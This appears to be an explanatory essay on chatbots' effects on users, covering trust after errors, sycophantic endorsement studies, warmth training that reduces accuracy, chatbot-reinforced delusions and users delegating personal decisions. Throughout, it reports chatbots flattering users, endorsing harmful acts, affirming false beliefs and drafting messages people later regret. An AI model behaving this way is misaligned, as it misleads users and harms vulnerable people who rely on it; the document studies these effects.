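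The 42% is a prediction people made about themselves. They would first have to notice the error, and the experiments on reliance give little reason to expect that they usually would. Someone who doesn't notice the error won't blame anyone for it. She may believe that the BBC reported something it didn't, and any damage to the BBC comes later, if she learns that the claim was false.

It isn't always unreasonable to suspect the outlet. A reader who finds a mistake in a summary, and doesn't open the article, can't tell whether the journalist or the chatbot made it. Let e be the share of the outlet's stories that are wrong, and d the chance that the chatbot distorts a story that was right. If the chatbot passes on the outlet's own mistakes unchanged, the chance that the outlet was at fault is

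e ÷ [e + (1 − e) × d]

Suppose the outlet gets 2% of its stories wrong. The made-up numbers below show how strongly the answer depends on what the reader thinks of the chatbot.

| Reader thinks the chatbot distorts | Chance that the outlet was at fault |
|---|---|
| 20% of correct stories | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 67% |

The people who trust AI summaries most should be the most likely to blame the newspaper for a summary's mistakes. If a third of adults do trust such summaries completely, outlets have more to fear from them than from sceptics. The BBC could test this with its existing data by comparing the answers of people who trust AI summaries with those of people who don't. An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could show people a faulty summary with an outlet's name on it, tell them about the mistake, and ask how much they trust the outlet before and after.

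Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults in spring 2025, also found that people hold media brands responsible. But it asked about AI that the media companies use themselves, so this result is unsurprising.

### Checking the doctor with a chatbot

In August 2026 several technology sites reported that AI was causing an "expertise recession", a decline in people's deference to professionals. The phrase and the numbers come from Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI chatbots and surveyed 15,428 adults. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reports that 64% felt more confident about challenging professional advice after checking with AI. In the same survey, 53% used AI to check what an expert had told them before deciding whether they agreed, and 46% said professional credentials carried less weight than they once had. Among those aged 18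 to 34, 70% were more comfortable questioning professionals, compared with 49% of those over 45.

Even a sample of 15,000 is unreliable if it is skewed. Neither TechRadar nor TechSpot, which also covered the survey, explains how Use.AI found its respondents or what it asked them. If they were mostly its own customers, or people who answer online surveys about AI, the percentages are weak evidence about anyone else. The company's release for a similar survey, *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*, names the regions it covered (the United States, Latin America, Europe and the UK) but doesn't describe its method either. Use.AI also has an obvious interest in the idea that people now consult AI before they believe a doctor.

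Even taken at face value, the results don't quite support the headlines, because people can feel able to challenge a doctor without losing confidence in doctors. A patient who looks up a diagnosis, asks two good questions and then takes the tablets would count towards both the 64% and the 53%, and many doctors would welcome such a patient. Only the question about credentials directly measures trust in professionals, and it seems to lead respondents to agree that AI is the reason. Respondents may have had other reasons, or none they could identify.

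Challenging an expert is often sensible. If a doctor is right 90% of the time and an independent chatbot is right 70% of the time, the doctor is only 79% likely to be right when they disagree, by the same calculation as for a confident user whose chatbot disagrees with her. A patient who has to choose at once should still follow the doctor, but a one-in-five chance of a mistake is a good reason to ask for an explanation or a test. It would be a mistake for her to treat the chatbot as the better judge, or to leave something out when she describes her symptoms to it. The doctor may have examined her and read her notes, while the chatbot has only what she typed, so they may disagree only because the chatbot had less information.

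Following patients through real consultations would give better evidence. Researchers could record the doctor's advice, the chatbot's answer, which one the patient believed and which proved right, then ask some months later how much the patient trusts the doctor. The only part of this that Use.AI's survey covers is how people say they feel. Its chief executive, Ihor Herasymov, is more careful than the headlines, and warns that people can learn to ask better questions without becoming able to judge the answers.

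The other Use.AI release suggests another way AI could weaken trust in experts. In that survey, 36% admitted using AI to explain something to someone without fully understanding it, and 44% said AI makes it harder to tell who is qualified. This release also gives no survey method, which is just as much of a problem here, but the mechanism is plausible. People who knew a subject used to sound different from people who didn't, and explanations taken from AI remove some of that difference. The nurse's friend in recruitment could send her a polished account of the job market written by the same kind of program she had already consulted, and she would count it as a second opinion.

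### Trust in the chatbot after a confident mistake

In experiments with clear feedback, people who discover that a chatbot was wrong trust it less. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had participants bet money on the answers of a simulated AI that displayed how confident it was. A few confident wrong answers damaged participants' trust, which recovered very slowly. Participants also did worse in the game because they no longer made good use of the AI once it had become reliable. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result a year later with their Marvin game.

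Slow recovery is not necessarily an overreaction. A simple way to estimate a chatbot's reliability is to count its right answers and its total answers, and start as though you had already seen one right answer and one wrong one:

estimated reliability = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

After ten right answers, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. One mistake lowers it to 11/13, or 85%, and it then takes eleven right answers in a row to get back to 92%. Trust can therefore fall quickly and recover slowly without anyone holding a grudge. A confident mistake should count for even more, because it also shows that the chatbot's confidence is a poor guide. To show that users overreact, researchers would need to compare people's loss of trust with a benchmark like this.

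Most users don't get this feedback. Participants in the betting game found out at once whether the AI had been right, but someone who asks a chatbot about a museum's opening hours learns the truth only by going there, and someone who asks why a war began may never learn it. Ding and colleagues expected participants who checked a random citation to trust the following answers less, since the citation was a fairly strong hint that something was wrong. Their trust did not fall significantly. Few people checked, so the test could have missed a small drop. A link to an unrelated page is also easy to dismiss as a glitch, and it doesn't show that the answer was false.

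A user's trust in a chatbot may depend more on how often they discover its mistakes than on how often it makes them. A lawyer who cites a case the chatbot invented will soon hear about it if the opposing lawyer looks up every case. But someone who asks a chatbot why a friend has gone quiet could rely on its answers for years without finding out when they are wrong.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares surveys from 17 countries, the first of them carried out in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adoption at work rose in all 17, while overall trust in AI fell and worry increased. The surveys don't link the decline in trust to chatbot mistakes. Some people surely thought less of chatbots after catching them making mistakes, but fears about jobs or misuse could equally have lowered trust. The meaning of "AI" has also changed for many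 people since 2022, when they might have been thinking of film recommendations or a satnav.

### Do people end up trusting nothing?

The EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, said in the study's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", which can deter them from taking part in democracy. The study could not test this prediction about audiences because it only rated chatbot answers, 2,709 in total.

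Advanced Television reports from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* that overall trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest since 2015, while the use of chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10% in a year. It is hard to infer from these figures that chatbot errors reduce trust. For errors to lower overall trust by one percentage point through direct experience, one in ten people who use chatbots for news would have to stop trusting the news because of those errors. That is possible, but it would be a large effect, and nobody has shown it. People may instead be turning to chatbots because they already distrust the news. Chatbots could also affect trust among people who never use them, for instance through stories about AI mistakes.

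Use of AI for news is higher in some places. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports a survey by Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, that found the BBC was still the dominant source of news. The British public doesn't seem to have given up on established outlets, although people can use a source they don't much trust.

Several of the findings above fit a shift in trust from one source to another better than a general loss of trust. People who check their doctor's advice with a chatbot are trusting the chatbot. Those who rate an answer more highly because it has a citation still value sources. In six countries surveyed for the *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), people's trust in AI search answers was "moderate and conditional". De Tender's prediction could still hold for some people, or over a longer period. General distrust would build up slowly,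 and a survey that covers one source at a time could miss it.

Campbell and colleagues found that mistrust and credulity can go together, so someone who trusts nothing could still be easily misled. A man who says that all newspapers lie may accept the next fluent answer he reads because he no longer has a source he would check it against. To find out whether chatbot errors have this effect, researchers would have to show one group errors and then reveal them, leave another group alone, and some weeks later measure how far each group trusts sources unrelated to the errors and how well it can tell true reports from false ones. De Tender's worry would be justified if trust fell equally for true and false reports, but if it fell only for false ones, the errors would have taught people something useful.

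## How validation changes feelings and certainty

If a nurse falls out with her ward manager and asks a chatbot who is in the right, she can check its answer only against her own memory. She can't look for a newspaper report, as she could if she doubted a chatbot's account of a strike.

### A one-sided account

Suppose the nurse types that her manager gave the senior post to a newer colleague, has hardly spoken to her since, and cancelled their last meeting. She is about 60% sure he meant to slight her. The chatbot replies that anyone would feel hurt, that she has been very patient, and that he has a pattern of disregarding her. She adds that he once forgot her name in front of a patient. The chatbot calls this another sign of the pattern, and by the end of the conversation she is 85% sure he meant to slight her.

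She supplied every fact in the conversation, and she already knew them all when she was 60% sure. The chatbot added the word "pattern", which turned a few incidents into a conclusion about the manager. It didn't ask why the colleague got the post, or whether the manager had cancelled other people's meetings that week. It restated her own opinion in better prose, and she may feel that she has had a second opinion.

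Her account is good evidence that she feels hurt, so the chatbot could reasonably sympathise without knowing anything else. But a claim about the manager's attitude needs evidence about the manager. A tactful friend might sympathise without commenting on his motives.

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, describe a different mistake that such a reply can encourage. They use *emotional plausibility* to mean the illusion that a system understands how the user feels, and *emotional truth* to mean the user's recognition that the system has no feelings. They call it "affective misinformation" when a chatbot creates the illusion and does nothing to encourage the recognition, even if every factual statement in the reply is correct.

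In early 2025, Bhat and Long tried ten prompts on each of six chatbots, including "I'm feeling lonely" and "What's the weather today?". The chatbots normally used warm, affirming language. Claude told a lonely user "I'm here for you" and "you matter", and Character.AI and Replika sometimes responded just as warmly to violent ideas. Bhat and Long also object to replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing, but this criticism is only partly fair because language models do produce text piece by piece.

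The paper examined how chatbots write and didn't test the effect on users. It cites research in which schoolchildren called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial, so knowing what a chatbot is doesn't stop people from responding to its warmth. The nurse, too, could know that the program feels nothing and still be too sure about her manager.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

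In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often chatbots endorse what their users have done. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts. One set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. The percentages below are shares of the replies that clearly took a side.

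| Prompts | Number | People endorsed the user | Models endorsed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts whose authors the community blamed | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean 49 percentage points. The chart for the advice questions shows each model's difference from the human figure of 39%, and the average difference is 48 points. If the 48% were a relative increase, models would have endorsed only about 58% of users. An earlier draft, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gave the headline figure as 50% and the advice-question average as 47%.

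The advice questions are better evidence than the forum posts that models lean towards the user. The human endorsement rate on the forum posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The models had to give one of two verdicts, so a model answering at random would have endorsed about 50% of these posters. To tell flattery from poor judgment, the researchers would also need posts where the community had cleared the poster.

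Most replies took no clear side. For statements about harmful acts, the typical model clearly approved or disapproved in 1,432 of 6,560 cases. If it endorsed 47% of those, it explicitly approved of roughly one harmful act in ten. The draft reports that when the researchers counted implicit approval or classified the replies in other ways, models still endorsed users far more often than people did. The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the results may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

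An endorsement is informative only if the adviser sometimes withholds it. Let p be the user's initial confidence that she is in the right, a the share of people in the right whom the adviser endorses, and b the share of people in the wrong whom it endorses. After an endorsement, her confidence should be

pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose she starts at 50% and the adviser endorses 95% of the people who are in the right.

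| People in the wrong whom the adviser also endorses | Her confidence after an endorsement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 51% | 65% |
| 95% | 50% |

The middle row uses the models' rate on the forum posts. The people who wrote those posts included enough damaging detail for strangers to blame them. The nurse might leave such details out, so her case may be closer to the bottom row. If a chatbot would have endorsed her whatever she had done, its endorsement should not change her mind at all.

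### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined having written one of four forum posts. The community had blamed the writer of each post, while GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants read a reply that sided either with them or with the community.

The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like. The researchers added the second experiment after the draft. In it, they told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

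In the third experiment, people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict in their lives. Hidden instructions made the model treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, the flattering version supported a user's decision not to invite a sister and praised their efforts to communicate. The critical version called excluding a brother unjustified and urged the user to consider the other person's perspective.

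The table shows the estimated difference between people who got the flattering reply and people who got the critical one. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
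| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

"Willingness to repair" combines three statements about apologising, doing something to improve matters, and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they knew far more about those disputes than the chatbot did. The published percentages imply that average willingness to repair was about 4.9 after the critical chat and 4.4 after the flattering one, so even the flattered group leaned towards making amends.

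The replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. One possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

Neither a friendly tone nor a label saying whether an AI wrote the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. This casts doubt on Bhat and Long's hope that chatbots can protect users by reminding them that they're talking to an AI. Such reminders might still prevent attachment, which the experiment didn't measure.

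### The missing comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots, with no group that went without one, and participants gave their ratings only after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The paper's finding that people became more convinced they were right is therefore relative to people whom a chatbot had just criticised. The gap of about one point in the live chats could mean that flattery raised certainty, that criticism lowered it, or both.

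The critical chatbot also had instructions to disapprove of whatever the user had done, although the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes. Some participants must have behaved well and been told they hadn't. If those people became less certain and readier to apologise, their feelings matched the facts less well than before. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, because the community had judged the writers to be at fault.

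Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, which makes that side of the comparison fairly realistic. But the study doesn't show how people would have felt without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who had no chat, and found that a sycophantic model brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together.

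### Why people don't discount the praise

People can probably tell, at least some of the time, when an AI is being overly agreeable. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants were asked directly about sycophancy and rated the more flattering chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Stanford University (2026) therefore probably goes too far in suggesting that participants in Cheng's experiments couldn't tell, although it reports that they rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective.

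Both results make sense if people notice the agreement and think they deserve it. An objective adviser would agree with someone who was in the right, and most people who describe a quarrel already believe they were. The nurse sees the chatbot agree with her without knowing what it would have told the manager if he had typed his version first.

The mistake matters because people who saw the adviser as more objective responded more strongly to flattery in the experiment that varied the source. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control how objective the adviser seemed.

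### Praise and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had a better baseline. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans chatted with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version that affirmed their views, and some with a version that questioned those views. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control and how certain they were of it before and after the chat.

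The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

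Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments about everyday use, at least on politics. It is also somewhat at odds with Cheng's finding that commercial models endorse users nearly as readily as a model instructed to do so. Companies may train their models to be balanced about political issues such as abortion and gun control, but not about users' personal relationships.

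The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of information and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment.

This fits Cheng's finding that a friendly tone had no effect on how people judged themselves. In the nurse's conversation, the compliment about her patience may have mattered less than the claim that her manager had a pattern of disregarding her, which sounds like information. The finding also suggests that a chatbot could comfort people without making them overconfident, as long as it didn't also make a selective case for their side. Political opinions are different from quarrels, though, and nobody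 has shown that this distinction between sympathy and selective argument holds for both.

### Enjoyment and effort

Braden Hall and William Hart compared agreeable, challenging and ordinary chatbots in an experiment described by Lee (2026) in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"). Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of the three chatbots.

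People liked the agreeable chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot produced much the same results as the agreeable one.

People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they also write at length when they are defending themselves. The experiment would be more convincing if it had tested whether participants could accurately describe the other person's position afterwards. Even so, it shows a problem with judging a chatbot by how much people enjoy it, because the conversation people would choose to repeat was not the one in which they did the most thinking.

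Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel tested different ways for a chatbot to disagree with 1,035 US adults about politics. Constructive challenges could reduce polarisation.

### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to be friendly can change what it tells people, though a friendly tone may do little harm by itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

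The warm versions made more mistakes than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Across the four tests, the increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

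*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that he thinks so. The original model replies that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invites the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and says that declassified documents support the idea.

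The researchers hadn't tried to teach the models anything false. They suggest that a model that learns warmth may also learn to avoid contradicting people, because the two often go together in human writing. To test whether the training process itself caused the errors, they trained three of the models on cold, concise replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability, so they hadn't become worse at everything.

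Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had smaller and less consistent effects. Companies may also train for warmth more carefully than the researchers did, checking accuracy at each stage. Still, the study shows that a standard ability test can miss the problem, and that sad people are among those most likely to get a wrong answer from a warm model. The nurse's mention that she was sleeping badly could make such a model's answer kinder but less reliable.

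In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about excessive flattery. Lee cites the company's analysis, published that May, as evidence that rewarding replies people like makes models more agreeable. The episode doesn't show how the flattery affected users, because measuring that would have required following them before and after the update. The replies in Cheng's imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, so the results don't depend on the withdrawn update.

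### Comfort and attachment

Validation can also make feelings fit the facts better. Someone who blames herself for her mother's stroke feels guiltier than the facts warrant, and a warm reply explaining that she didn't cause it would correct her mistaken belief. People who have left a violent partner may need to hear that they were right to go. A chatbot that challenged everyone equally would serve people in either situation badly.

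*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a review of chatbots and mental health, notes that some users report feeling happier, gaining insight without being judged, and having fewer suicidal thoughts. It describes people using chatbots for companionship and emotional support amid widespread isolation and long waits for therapy. Estimates of how common this use is range from 2% to 24%. Without a chatbot, someone who is months from a first appointment may have no one to talk to at night.

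Users' own reports are reasonable evidence that they felt comforted, but weaker evidence that the chatbot improved their lives. People who got nothing from it have probably stopped using it, and some of those who felt better would have recovered anyway. We also can't infer from one evening's relief whether a person will be less lonely three months later.

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT looked at longer use in two studies in 2025, one a four-week trial. The main result, as Dohnány and colleagues summarise it, was that people who used chatbots heavily tended to be lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent on them. The most isolated participants accounted for this pattern. The heaviest users of ChatGPT were also more likely to see it as a friend.

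These results concern how much people used a chatbot, so they can't by themselves show that using it made anyone lonely. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and the hours they spend on it could then replace time with other people and make them lonelier. A chatbot could also help some users make contact with others, for example by helping them rehearse a difficult phone call.

If a small group accounts for the harm, averages will be misleading. Suppose loneliness rises by two points on a ten-point scale for one user in twenty and doesn't change for the rest. The average rises by only 0.1 points, which looks trivial even though some people are much lonelier. Describing those people's experience as typical would be just as misleading.

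### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who formed or became more attached to plainly false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues describe press reports of delusions, suicide and attempted homicide. Two of the team treat patients in the UK and have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* mentions a young woman with no earlier psychiatric history who went to hospital, a case documented by clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco.

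Dohnány and colleagues think a feedback loop may be responsible. A user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot's reply takes it seriously. The user then becomes more certain and writes more forcefully, and the chatbot's next reply is based partly on that message. They compare the result to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

A simple model shows why such a loop might affect few people and affect them badly. Suppose the user's conviction first rises by an amount d. The chatbot's replies shift by b times the change in the user, and the user then shifts by a times the change in the replies. If ab is less than 1, the total rise in conviction is

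d ÷ (1 − ab)

With a at 0.5 and b at 0.8, the total rise is about 1.7 times the original, and the conversation soon settles. With a at 0.9 and b at 1, it is ten times the original. If ab reaches 1, nothing inside the conversation stops the growth. The same chatbot is therefore riskier for people who give a lot of weight to new information. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis often form confident beliefs from little evidence, and that isolated people have fewer chances to test a belief on someone else.

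Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This supports the claim that a model can adapt to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. As the researchers recognise, it provides very little evidence about people, because a language model played the user.

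Real conversations can last for days, which gives the chatbot much more of the user's writing to work from. Penn State reports that storing details about a user during long conversations could make a chatbot more likely to agree with them, based on a study of 38 people who used one in their daily lives for two weeks. This makes the chatbot's part in the loop more plausible, but the study was small and wasn't about delusions.

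Nobody knows how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether they cause them in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Some cases will coincide with heavy use by chance. If one person in 5,000 developed a psychotic illness each year, 700 million users would include 140,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. People who are becoming ill may also stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use could be an early symptom.

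Those possibilities don't rule out harm. A chatbot could strengthen an existing delusion or delay someone from seeking help without having caused the illness. Saved conversations could help doctors tell these cases apart, since doctors could see whether the person already held a belief before the chatbot began agreeing with it.

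## Handing over personal decisions, and whether choices get worse

Saved conversations also show how often people ask a chatbot to settle personal matters for them. The nurse could ask whether her manager treated her unfairly, then whether she should resign, then what her letter should say. She might send the letter within an hour, having read it only once. Researchers can see such requests in chat logs, but they usually can't tell whether people chose worse than they would have alone.

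### Beliefs, judgments and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for three kinds of distortion. A chatbot can distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that a colleague is plotting against her. It can also distort her value judgments if she lets it decide what is right or what matters to her, and her actions if it makes a choice or writes a message that should express her own values.

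The Decoder repeats an example in which all three happen in one conversation. Someone in a troubled relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative. Claude agrees without asking any questions, tells them to prioritize protecting themselves over talking, and drafts a confrontational message, which the person sends.

AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from a summary by Anthropic.

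| What the chatbot could distort | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to it | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

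These rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. Software made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for health and wellness. The overall rate therefore greatly understates the risk for someone who asks mainly about her marriage.

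Anthropic later studied 37,657 conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. More than three quarters were about health, careers, relationships or money. The company reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of such conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and seldom by inventing facts. It most often agreed about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which the nurse's chatbot also got wrong. Users generally asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. In one group of conversations, people kept returning for romantic messages. Claude wrote the messages, including emojis, and told people how many hours to wait before sending them.

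### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues measured what they call "disempowerment potential". They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and knows far more than the patient. She could harm the patient, but whether she does depends on how she uses her position. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write his apology may still mean every word of it.

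The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), but none of value judgments. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and then regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." In another group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs, and most still held them.

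The counts of actual harm are probably too low. Someone who regrets sending a message has no particular reason to tell Claude, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a complaint made in a new one.

The severe rates could be too high. Over 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but that figure would include a moderate case graded as severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly graded just one conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, about two thirds of the reported cases would be errors. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

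All the conversations also come from one company's product, and two of the four researchers work there. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. The team has published its grading instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own logs.

People often seem to like these conversations. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. This may be because people notice when they regret a message but not when they believe something false.

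It also means a company could make its chatbot worse by training it on such ratings. In a test on artificial prompts, Anthropic's reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the risky replies. Some of the approval is presumably deserved, since a person who has struggled for days to write a difficult message may be right to be grateful when a chatbot writes it.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, or its users may have become more willing to confide in it. People may also have had less reason to rate technical conversations as models made fewer simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

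### Asking an oracle

In *Who's in Charge?*, an AI model had to judge how much influence a conversation might have. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asks the simpler question of what people want from a chatbot when they bring it a personal matter. It distinguishes requests for a verdict, which treat the chatbot as an oracle, from requests for help reaching their own. Its scheme covers four tasks, shown here with questions the nurse might ask.

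| Task | Chatbot as oracle | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Is my manager avoiding me?" | Contextualizer: "Why might a manager cancel a meeting?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was he unfair to me?" | Deliberator: "What would make a promotion unfair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I resign?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter" | Editor: "Make my draft politer" |

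In two public collections of chats, users asked for a verdict in over 90% of their questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong, and in roughly half of their requests about choosing or writing.

To see how individuals' habits change, the team built a tool that sorted people's own chat histories. Fifty-two Americans used it on 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a personal question was an oracle question rose by 40% a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of her personal questions one year would do so in about 58% the next. Requests to interpret people and to make decisions became more common, while requests for a range of options became rarer.

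Oracle questions, however, did not rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. The number of oracle questions still more than doubled each year, mostly because people were sending twice as many messages of every kind. In WildChat, a public collection covering April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle questions didn't change significantly either. The evidence for a rise therefore comes from 52 people, all of whom already used chatbots for personal matters.

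Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. Afterwards, 51 accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they intended to ask fewer oracle questions. Yet 25 thought they were using AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it too much and four wanted to use it more.

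The tool may have caused some of the discomfort, because it labelled oracle questions "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternatives "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want a high score on the first. How someone phrases a question is also weak evidence of what they do with the answer. People ask their friends "Should I resign?" too, and they don't usually resign just because a friend says yes.

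### Whether people follow the advice

Many people act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a real problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it.

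The advice made little difference to how people felt. Just after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, between 6% and 8% of people had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, so there was no sign that the advice had seriously harmed a small number of people.

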